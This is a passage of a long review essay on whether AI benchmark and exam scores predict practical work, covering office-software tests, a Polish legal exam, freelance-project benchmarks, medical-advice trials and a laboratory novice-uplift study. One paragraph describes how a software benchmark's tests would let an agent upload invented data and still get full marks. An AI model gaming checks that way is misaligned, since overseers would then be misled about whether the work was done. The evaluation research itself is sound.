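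Model size is another possible explanation for why scores correlate. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 downloadable models on 19 sets of puzzles, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. A single factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the puzzles shared, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Kearns argues that this factor is largely a stand-in for size, but removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation only from 0.64 to 0.48. Among models of the same size, those that were better at one puzzle still tended to be better at the others. Kearns acknowledges that the puzzles are contrived and bear little resemblance to real situations.

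The correlations are useful for prediction even if their cause is unclear. Zhu predicted each work-like benchmark from the other 11. A simple average of those 11 explained 77% of the differences between configurations, and three factors explained 81%. This improvement is small. It is statistically clear with linear methods, which fitted the data best, but reverses with methods based on decision trees. Three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, so the extra information is not specific to work. But the 11 predictors always included the other three work-like benchmarks. Zhu did not try to predict all four from the academic benchmarks alone, which might explain less than 77% of the differences.

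Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, come closer to that test. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability number for each model and used it to predict the model's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take people. The capability number explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, explained 75% on their own, and the median among the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Six benchmarks did better than the combined number, including the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath with 97%, but each had data on at most 13 models, and high figures are easy to get with so few. GPQA Diamond scores are therefore a good guide to which models can handle longer tasks at a computer, although the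 test includes no such tasks.

This is evidence that exam scores are useful. Someone who knows only that one model scored 40% on hard science questions and another 85% should expect the second to be better at most office work too.

In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) generated requests that workers in different occupations might send to a chatbot, had ten models answer them, and had another model judge the replies. For 43 occupations that GDPval also covers, the models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.67 with their rankings on GDPval. In most comparisons, these scores predicted GDPval at least as well as general benchmarks did. But with only ten models, a correlation of 0.67 for a single occupation is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. The study also bears on exams only indirectly, because the requests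 were not exam questions, but it indicates that even questions written for an occupation predict work in that occupation imperfectly.

How closely two tests' scores agree also seems to depend on how much content they share. Thellmann and colleagues compared translations of MMLU, a widely used English-language benchmark, with tests originally written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. Depending on the test, pairs of their 29 models ranked in the same order on both versions about 75% to 95% of the time. Agreement was lowest for questions about Swedish people and events, though this was also the only test that required written answers, which may have contributed. Translated MMLU scores added no significant information about results on this test once the researchers had accounted for a model's size and its command of the language. They did add information about results on Swedish university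 entrance and professional licensing exams, whose content overlaps more with MMLU. Since exam scores can differ this much from one another, there is no reason to assume that they track performance in practical work.

### From a ranking to a particular job

Exam scores can correlate highly with success at work whether models succeed often or rarely. Suppose three models score 80%, 90% and 95% on an exam and complete 2%, 4% and 5% of their tasks at work. The correlation is exactly 1, though every model fails at least 95% of its tasks. If they completed 92%, 94% and 95% of the tasks instead, the correlation would still be 1. Zhu's analysis puts every benchmark on a scale with a mean of zero, which removes the absolute level of performance. GDPval's score on this leaderboard is a rating from head-to-head comparisons, so it measures which model's work judges prefer, and a client may still find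 the preferred work unacceptable.

Predictions for a single model are also fairly rough. When Zhu predicted scores on a work-like benchmark from the average of the other benchmarks, the typical error was 0.47 standard deviations. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, two models with predictions half a standard deviation apart will be ranked in the wrong order about 23% of the time. Some errors are much larger. One version of xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 1.14 standard deviations higher on GDPval than even a three-factor statistical model predicted, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was among those that did notably worse than predicted.

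Choosing a model is harder than these averages suggest, because an employer usually chooses between a few of the best. If scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.79 among all models falls to about 0.47 among the top tenth on the exam. Developers also seem to specialise. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better on a software benchmark than their general capability predicted, and several did worse than predicted on a benchmark that involved images. Google's models tended to show the opposite pattern. A roofing firm that used a general ranking to choose a model for assessing photographs of storm damage could easily pick the wrong one.

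These data do not even roughly predict performance on physical work. None of Zhu's 12 benchmarks includes a physical task, and Zhu left the only candidate with images out of the main analysis because too few models had scores on it. Wan and colleagues generated requests for all 1,016 occupations in the US government's classification, including manual ones, but a model can respond to them only in text. When they separately estimated how much working time a chatbot could save, the most common obstacle was that the task required physical interaction.

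Zhu points out that when a benchmark tests an ability that other benchmarks do not represent, it needs an external criterion, meaning a real-world outcome that its scores should predict. For machining, this could be the share of finished parts that pass inspection. Finding more correlations between written tests cannot replace measuring that outcome. For example, researchers had to test Marines on grenade throwing to find out how poorly written aptitude scores predict it.

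## Tests of work done at a computer

Outcomes are easiest to measure directly when the product is a file. A model with the right software can take the practical part of a word processing exam or complete a freelance design job, and an examiner can open the resulting file as they would a person's. The model doesn't need a robot to do the work, so bad results can't be caused by a robot's hardware.

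### The practical part of China's computer exam

China's National Computer Rank Examination certifies computer skills and has tested more than 110 million people. Its office modules combine multiple-choice questions with practical work in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The practical work counts for 60% of the marks at Level 1 and 80% at Level 2. *Mind the Gap* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned 200 of the practical tasks into a benchmark called OfficeEval.

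Each task starts from a document and typically asks for 5 to 15 changes to it. In one Word task, the candidate turns a plain text into a brochure with a header image, three columns, a watermark and mail-merge labels. A program checks 20 to 70 details of each finished file and gives partial credit. Setting one phrase in the right font, for example, earns 0.8 of the task's 100 points.

Lv and colleagues tested models in two ways. In the single-attempt setting, a model wrote a program to edit the document and had no chance to run it first. In the other setting, it worked as an agent, meaning a language model run in a loop with tools so that it can carry out tasks of many steps. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which could run their code, read the error messages and try again for up to an hour. These are the average marks out of 100:

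| System | Word | Excel | PowerPoint | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, single attempt | 30.2 | 55.9 | 23.2 | 36.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single attempt | 41.6 | 44.9 | 24.0 | 36.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 42.3 | 66.3 | 50.7 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 57.4 | 82.2 | 67.0 | 68.8 |

The pass mark of 60 applies to the whole exam, including the multiple-choice part that the benchmark leaves out. If these averages held at Level 2, GPT-5.5 in Codex would earn 55 points from the practical work and need a quarter of the multiple-choice marks to pass. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code would need 88% of them. With a single attempt, either model would total about 49 points and fail, even with a perfect multiple-choice score.

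GPT-5.5 would get the same mark on a closed-book written exam in both settings because its knowledge doesn't change, but its practical mark nearly doubles when it has tools and can correct itself. A written score therefore can't predict the practical score unless one also knows what tools the model will have. Lv and colleagues caution that the agents could also control the Office programs directly, so the ability to retry may explain only part of the gain.

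In the single-attempt setting, about two in five programs written by the two leading models crashed. The agents' code almost always ran. In most of their remaining losses, they found the right object and attempted the right operation but got a detail wrong, such as a style name, colour code or animation setting. Lv and colleagues attribute 97% of Codex's non-crash losses to missing knowledge of such details, though they warn that their rough classification may overstate the share.

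Human candidates hardly need this knowledge, because they pick an animation from a gallery of pictures, while an agent that works by writing code has to supply the animation's internal name. The exam therefore makes different demands on people and on these agents, and an agent that used the mouse and screen might lose marks elsewhere. Some of the lost marks would also matter little in an office. On one task, Claude Opus 4.7 built a footer by hand instead of using Word's template, a difference that a colleague reading the printed page might never notice.

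Other failures would matter more. On 23 tasks, Codex scored lower than GPT-5.5 did with a single attempt, sometimes because it damaged a working document while trying to improve it. Lv and colleagues say this doesn't happen in human work, but people may also damage documents while revising them.

These tests have no proper human baseline. Solutions that exam candidates had posted online averaged 95.5, which shows that high marks are possible but doesn't show how well people do in the exam room.

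### A knowledge test and a ruling from the same exam

OfficeEval has no written score to compare with its practical score. A Polish experiment has both, for a job in which the practical work is also written. Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. Its entrance exam has a multiple-choice test of legal knowledge, a written ruling on an invented case, and an interview. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the first two parts of the 2025 exam.

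They ran the models after the human candidates had finished, without having seen the questions, under the same time limits, and submitted the first output without corrections. The official jury graded the rulings. Karp and colleagues also had another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, grade them against the official criteria and a correct legal analysis. All marks are out of 100:

| Model | Knowledge test | Ruling, jury's mark | Ruling, GPT-4o's mark |
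|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 70 | 8 | 85 |

Claude's score of 40 is misleading because usage limits let it answer only 30 of the 50 questions in time, and it got 20 of those right. To pass, a ruling needed at least 50 points and no fundamental errors, and none of the three met either requirement.

Bielik, a small Polish model, scored within four points of GPT-4.1 on the knowledge test but 29 points below it on the ruling. Bielik's ruling was dated before the appeal it decided and referred to claims that did not exist. GPT-4.1's ruling looked real at first glance, but it misidentified the legal issue and filled its reasoning with irrelevant precedents. The jury gave every model zero points for its use of legal provisions, even though the models, unlike the human candidates, could search statutes and earlier rulings.

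The models did parts of the job very well. On 101 earlier cases, GPT-4.1 was about 98% accurate at extracting formal facts such as dates, fees and the number of parties. Claude's decision in the exam case was largely correct, and the jury objected mainly to its reasons. Claude might have received full marks on a closed question that asked only for the outcome.

Karp and colleagues cite a similar result from Brazil, where models passed the multiple-choice stage of the bar exam but specialists found the models' legal petitions incomplete or procedurally deficient. The Polish evidence is weak on its own because it covers one case and three models that are now old. The software around the models also affected the results. Karp and colleagues chose an elaborate search system because it had done best on past exams, but GPT-4.1 would have scored 84 on the 2025 knowledge test with a simpler system.

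### Samples of paid work

Even practical exams consist of tasks that examiners invented, but several newer benchmarks start from work that professionals have done in their jobs. The best known is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. The experts who wrote the tasks had 14 years of experience on average. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file.

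For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the model's work with the human expert's, without being told which was which. They spent over an hour on each comparison. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its products rated as good as the human ones or better. This result is much better than one would expect from the Polish jury's marks, and it covers far more kinds of work. But the comparison measures preference, so it doesn't show how many of the products a client would have accepted.

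Patwardhan and colleagues limited GDPval to occupations that are "predominantly digital". They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output and chose the digital occupations with the largest total wages in each. An occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency. GPT-4o classified the tasks. To check the result, they compared it with an established economic measure of manual and cognitive work and found, as expected, that the digital share was lower where work was more manual.

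The paper presents the restriction as a first step, not as a claim that manual work matters less. It aims to measure what models can do before businesses adopt them, and work that ends in a file can be tested now. That justification is reasonable, but under the 60% rule, up to two fifths of an occupation's weighted tasks may not be digital, so even a perfect score would not cover the whole occupation.

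*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on more complete pieces of work. Its 240 projects came mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Trained evaluators compared the agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work was acceptable and at least as good as the freelancer's.

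In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' products, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Agents succeeded at tasks that included separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, designing logos and writing code for interactive charts.

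GDPval and the Remote Labor Index tested some of the same models at about the same time and produced very different results. Mazeika and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of work, since GDPval concentrates on tasks that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web. A model could draft a report almost as well as an expert and still be unable to deliver a usable floor plan.

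*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of computer work. Its benchmark has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, though 323 of the tasks were still awaiting a final check when the paper came out. More than 250 specialists helped to build it, drawing on projects that had taken them days or weeks. One group of 18 tasks involves G-code, the instructions that computer-controlled machine tools follow. On tasks like these, the scoring program can set the whole score to zero if the tool would collide with something, however accurate the rest of the part is. These tasks let an agent attempt the programming in a machinist's job, but not physical work such as clamping the part in place.

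The public tasks fall into three tiers, with some overlap. The Near-Term tier has 67 tasks that leading agents can partly complete, Full-Spectrum has 55 tasks that cover every field, and Last-Exam has the 38 hardest. GPT-5.5 in Codex fully completed 38% of the Near-Term tasks, 23% of Full-Spectrum and 0% of Last-Exam. Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code completed 34%, 21% and 0%, and no system completed more than one Last-Exam task. The zeros are partly a result of how the tiers were drawn up, because Sun and colleagues describe Last-Exam as tasks on which most agents fail completely.

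GPT-5.5 in Codex fully completed little more than a third of the Near-Term tasks, but with partial credit it averaged 65 out of 100 on them, close to its 69 on OfficeEval. A partly finished file may save a lot of time if somebody can quickly complete it, but the share of completed tasks matters more if the file goes straight to a customer.

Sun and colleagues also examined why Claude Opus 4.7 failed in Claude Code. About three quarters of the failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, which they attributed mainly to missing knowledge of the field. This suggests that models sometimes lack the knowledge a task requires, not just the ability to act on it. The agents often wrote improvised scripts where the specialists would have used dedicated software. An exam may cover the facts of a field without covering which program an architect would open or which method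 an engineer would consider appropriate.

### How quickly the scores change

A low score on any of these tests applies only to the models available at the time. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports automation rates on the Remote Labor Index of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the rise to July 2026, so the best score had increased about sixfold in nine months.

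Clark gives the new score as 16.1%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explains in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that evaluators had at first judged only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the tests. The later figure of 15.8% corresponds to 38 successes out of all 240.

Part of this progress came from the agents' setup rather than from better models. The new agents had up to 24 hours for each project, more than 30 professional programs and, where useful, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent played a demanding client and sent work back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project instead of the default $50, because it costs more to run. The center argues that this setup is closer to how people use the models. That makes the new figures more relevant to employers, but comparing them with those from October 2025 means comparing whole systems, not just models.

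On Agents' Last Exam, three successive Anthropic models in Claude Code completed 13.2%, 15.8% and 22.0% of the tasks. How much OpenAI's models improved depended on the program running them. In Codex, GPT-5.4 completed 7.2% and GPT-5.5 completed 24.0%, but in OpenClaw, another program for running agents, they completed 20.5% and 21.1%. Most of the gain in Codex came from how well each model worked with that program. Across well-built systems, however, Sun and colleagues find that the choice of model makes about three times as much difference as the choice of agent software.

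On GDPval, too, OpenAI's leading models improved roughly linearly up to GPT-5. Telling GPT-5 to check its work more carefully raised its win rate by five percentage points. The 47.6% figure for Claude Opus 4.1 dates from autumn 2025, so it is very likely too low for current models. The OfficeEval and Agents' Last Exam figures come from models available by June 2026 and will become outdated in the same way.

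One model can score very differently on two tests of computer work on the same date. GPT-5.5 scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, where agents complete tasks by typing commands, but completed 23% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam that need no graphical software.

### Who checks the work

Anyone with an answer key can mark a multiple-choice paper, but judging a floor plan or a legal ruling takes some of the skill needed to produce one. GPT-4o gave all three Polish rulings 28 out of 30 for their use of legal provisions, while the jury gave them zero. Its scores for the language of GPT-4.1's and Claude's rulings were close to the jury's, so it seems to have detected the style of a ruling but not the legal errors.

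GPT-4o is an old model, but a much more capable judge made a similar mistake on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety built an agent that opened and inspected the files as a client would, and adjusted it until its overall success rate for earlier models matched the human evaluators' figure of about 3%. The agent then gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 success rates of 17.9% and 18.8%, two to three times the rates human evaluators found, though it still ranked the models well.

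In one project, GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made good-looking pictures with an image generator, but the 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a judge can discover only by opening it.

Fixed checking programs are more consistent, but they check only what somebody thought to include. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, examined 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software work. In 13 of them, an agent could alter data it was supposed to preserve and still pass every test. One task asks for a script that uploads a list of users. Six tests check, among other things, that the script runs and that a non-empty file arrives in the right place. None compares the file with the original list, so an agent could upload invented users and get full marks.

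Human evaluators are the best available standard, but they disagree too. On GDPval, two experts agreed about 71% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues report 94% agreement on the Remote Labor Index, which is less impressive than it looks because almost all the work was bad. If two evaluators each accepted 3% of the products at random, they would agree with probability

0.97² + 0.03² = 0.94

The evaluators were surely not choosing at random, but the figure is weak evidence of whether they would agree on borderline work. This matters more as agents improve and more of their work becomes borderline. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall.

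### What job samples leave out

To make a test fair and repeatable, benchmark designers have to make tasks clearer than they often are at work. GDPval's requests contain all the necessary context, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is, as Patwardhan and colleagues point out. When they gave a model less context, it did worse. The Remote Labor Index takes its briefs from freelancers who had already finished the projects, and the researchers asked them for any missing information. A freelancer with a vague brief would ask the client for details, such as what kind of bathroom they wanted. An agent taking the test can't ask, but it rarely needs to because the brief already includes those details.

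These tests mostly leave out work with other people. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work that depends on a team, such as project management. GDPval excludes communication between people, proprietary software and tasks that involve "extensive tacit knowledge". The last exclusion matters most here, because the remaining tasks can show that a model turns a clear request into a good document, but not that it can account for what an experienced colleague would notice without being told.

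A distinction from Hua and colleagues helps sort these omissions. If the task asks for something and the scoring ignores it, as with the invented users, the benchmark has a gap that its makers should close or report. If the missing step was never part of the task, the score can still be valid for what the benchmark claims to measure. In one GDPval task, the model acts as a manager of government grants and produces a document, but getting that document signed and filed is part of the wider job, not the task. The score is sound evidence about the document but misleading when used to claim that the model can manage grants.

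Brand and Burnham (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They expect models that score higher on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to be more useful, but say the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that a model could take over a whole digital profession. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) also found that agent benchmarks are concentrated in different areas from those where most labour and economic value lie. Agents' Last Exam corrects much of this imbalance for computer work, but it deliberately excludes sectors whose main work is not digital.

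Mistakes also have no consequences in these tests. A corrupted file and a slightly ugly logo each count as one failed project, though the corrupted file would matter far more to a client who discovered it an hour before a deadline. A success rate doesn't show how often an agent fails badly or whether it gives any warning when it does, both of which an employer would want to know.

Even the long tasks are short compared with a job. Sun and colleagues stop each run after five hours, and the average project in the Remote Labor Index took a freelancer 29 hours. Agents on the index did not do worse on projects that took people longer, so length alone may not be the obstacle. But a job is also a series of tasks for the same employer. Suppose an agent does one task a day and gets each right 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it has a 36% chance of getting through 20 working days without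 a mistake. A person with the same error rate would start with the same odds but would normally hear about mistakes and try not to repeat them. To test whether an agent does the same, researchers would have to keep it in one job for months.

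## Trials in which people act on a model's advice

Even several months in one job would test an agent only on what it can do through a computer. To test a model on other work, a person can act on its advice while an examiner grades what the person does. In a randomised trial of this kind, researchers randomly assign participants either to use the model or to join a control group, which usually uses a search engine instead. The groups should differ at the start only by chance, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the model if it is too large to be explained by chance.

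Several things have to go right for the pair to succeed:

P(success) = P(informed) × P(right advice) × P(followed) × P(done properly)

Success takes four steps: the person tells the model the relevant facts, the model gives the right advice, the person recognises and decides to follow it, and the person carries it out. If each step has an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the pair succeeds 41% of the time. A model that always gave the right advice would raise this only to 51%. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and requires only an answer, so an exam score is mainly evidence about the second step.

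### Ten medical scenarios

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested every step except the last. They recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024. Three doctors had written ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on what the patient should do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The doctors' list includes meningitis and bleeding around the brain.

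Each participant played the patient in one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind the choice. One group consulted OpenAI's GPT-4o, another Meta's Llama 3, and a third Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers.

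When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the model users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the model users' answers contained a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group's answers would have contained one.

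The groups chose the right course of action about equally often, roughly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The models could help less here, because even when given the full scenario they chose correctly only 56.3% of the time. A participant who gave the model every detail and followed its advice exactly would still often have chosen the wrong course.

### Where the information got lost

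Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows how much was lost before the model gave its advice and how much was lost afterwards.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the model named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but this fell to 69% when a member of the public described the symptoms. Users included a relevant condition in less than 35% of their final answers, so they left it out in about half or more of the conversations where one had come up.

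The first loss came partly from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added more symptoms. The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user gave more detail. In another, a model gave a user in Britain an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

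The second loss occurred when users chose among the model's suggestions. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and users named 1.33. Only 34.0% of the suggestions were on the doctors' list, compared with 38.7% of the conditions users named. People who picked at random from the suggestions would have got about 34% right, so the users could hardly tell the good suggestions from the bad. A doctor who heard the same suggestions would know which to take seriously. The exam questions never test whether a model can help a layperson make this choice, because the model makes it itself.

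### Exam questions beside conversations

Bean and colleagues tested whether an exam benchmark would have predicted these results, using 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. For each of the three models and ten scenarios, they compared the model's exam score with its users' results. The exam score was higher than the users' score for choosing a course of action in 26 of the 30 comparisons, and higher than their score for naming a condition in all 30. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users' answers were right.

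The size of these gaps means little by itself, because choosing among printed options is a different task from naming a condition unprompted. The more informative finding is that models' exam scores were largely uncorrelated with their users' results. Users were little more likely to do well on a scenario when the model had done well on exam questions about the conditions in it.

This is limited evidence against exam scores, because each comparison involves only a couple of dozen exam questions on average and about 60 answers from users. Chance can therefore move the two figures by about eight and six percentage points, which shrinks the correlation between them. Most of the variation was also between medical topics, and with only three models, the trial cannot show whether people get better help from models with higher exam scores overall. It does suggest that a hospital could not use such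 questions to find the topics on which patients would get poor help.

Simulated patients are cheaper than human participants, but they also proved a poor guide to how people would do. Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and their scores on the different scenarios were unrelated to people's scores. In 26 of the 30 combinations, they chose the right course of action either every time or never, whereas real people varied. A model playing a patient probably describes symptoms more completely than someone with a headache would, though the trial did not test this explanation.

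The participants were not ill. They were paid £2.25 to take part, and they read about symptoms that someone else had described. A frightened person might search harder or describe the symptoms less well, so it is unclear whether the trial overestimates or underestimates how well real patients would do.

### Newer models and better-informed users

All three models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with newer models, and Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher scores on medical benchmarks would improve users' results or only widen the gap between the two. A model that asked better questions could reduce the first loss.

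Models from 2026 can ask patients questions, but they often give advice first. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) scripted four patients who open with vague messages such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". That patient turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped insulin, which makes the vomiting an emergency. In 9 of 12 conversations in July 2026, three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any question. None did so when given a short instruction to ask first, but only one of the three began the vomiting case by asking about long-term illness or medication. Each conversation ran once and no real patient took part, so the result shows how these models tend to behave, but not how often that behavior harms anyone.

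In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people compared an ordinary assistant with one that asks for context before answering, and significantly preferred the second for its helpfulness and relevance. The comparison measured preferences, and people can prefer an assistant that is wrong. A model's advice can also be inconsistent. According to HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, a German article on tests of ChatGPT, GPT-5's advice on whether to seek care was right on some attempts and wrong on others in 42% of cases, even though the testers entered identical text each time.

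Users with medical training can benefit much more from a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial that randomised 68 students. Those with a model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On a case of rare blood vessel inflammation, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right, and none of the others did. Medical students know which findings matter and understand the names of the diseases a model suggests, which may be why they avoided the losses in the British trial. The two trials also used different models and cases, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of training.

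Professional training does not protect people against wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 licensed physicians who assess skin conditions made 736 pairs of decisions with a model's help. The researchers included cases in which the model's answer or citations were wrong and did not tell the physicians. The physicians became more accurate overall, but they also relied on the model when it was wrong. Experts can also make too little use of good advice. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI system than without it, and worse than the system did alone.

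### Novices in a laboratory

In all these studies, the participants' part ended with a decision. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the Korean exam benchmark, had people do hands-on laboratory work. Earlier studies of such work had at most ten participants or covered short tasks. In the new trial, 153 novices worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

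The trial was motivated by biosecurity, because models had begun to beat specialists on written laboratory questions and policymakers wanted to know whether a model could help an untrained person do dangerous work. One of the trial's senior authors recalls in a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in the trial could use o3, among other models.

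Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. All received safety training and a four-hour course in using language models before being randomly assigned to one of two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, but with language models blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The organisers told participants the goal of each task, but participants had to work out for themselves how to reach it, which materials to choose and how to use the equipment. The staff who graded the results did not know which group a sample came from.

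Three of the five tasks formed the core: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

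The interval is wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. They calculate that, at the observed rates, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A trial of this size would miss even a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time. The main result therefore rules out a dramatic improvement, such as most of the novices finishing, but it is poor evidence that models made no difference.

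Other results mostly favoured the group with models, which had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059 on a one-sided test for improvement). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner on this task. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and more people completed the step with models than without in 21 of them.

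The researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model to estimate how much access to language models would help with a typical task of this kind. They estimated that access would make the success rate 1.42 times as high, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after finding that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the one they registered in advance. They interpret the results as showing that mid-2025 models gave novices a modest benefit without making them much more likely to complete complex procedures, and that benchmarks may overestimate how much models help in a physical laboratory.

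How people used the models may partly explain the result. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture, although a photograph can show a model things that a novice could not describe. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that sterile technique, or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text, which fits what Polanyi wrote about tacit knowledge. Yet more than half of the control group mastered growing cells without a teacher or a language model, although the researchers had expected this task to be hard for that reason.

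Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Heavy users did no better at growing cells than light users, but extra use may still have helped, because people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

### Hands or advice

When a novice fails after asking a model for help, the cause may be poor technique or bad advice, and the overall success rate does not show which. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations to find out. They work with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and did the analysis with researchers from RAND, an American policy institute.

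The DNA task began with a choice of materials from a list. This step required only analyzing data on a computer, so a language model should have been good at it. In the original trial, 60 people in the group with models requested materials, and the researchers counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. Only 12 completed the task, so it looked as if 44 people had the right plan but failed at the lab work.

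However, many people had requested several materials of which only some were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked. Counting only them raises the success rate at the bench from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). More people failed because their plan was unworkable (31) than failed with a workable plan (17).

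The 41% figure may slightly overstate the novices' skill, because people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful at the bench. Some of the 27 may have ignored good advice, but the conversations show that the models often gave incorrect advice, and Hong and colleagues had also noticed wrong recommendations on this task. The gap between o3's results on written tests and the novices' results therefore came partly from the written advice, not just from the lab work. Specialists had written the virology questions in technical terms, while the novices had to work out what to ask.

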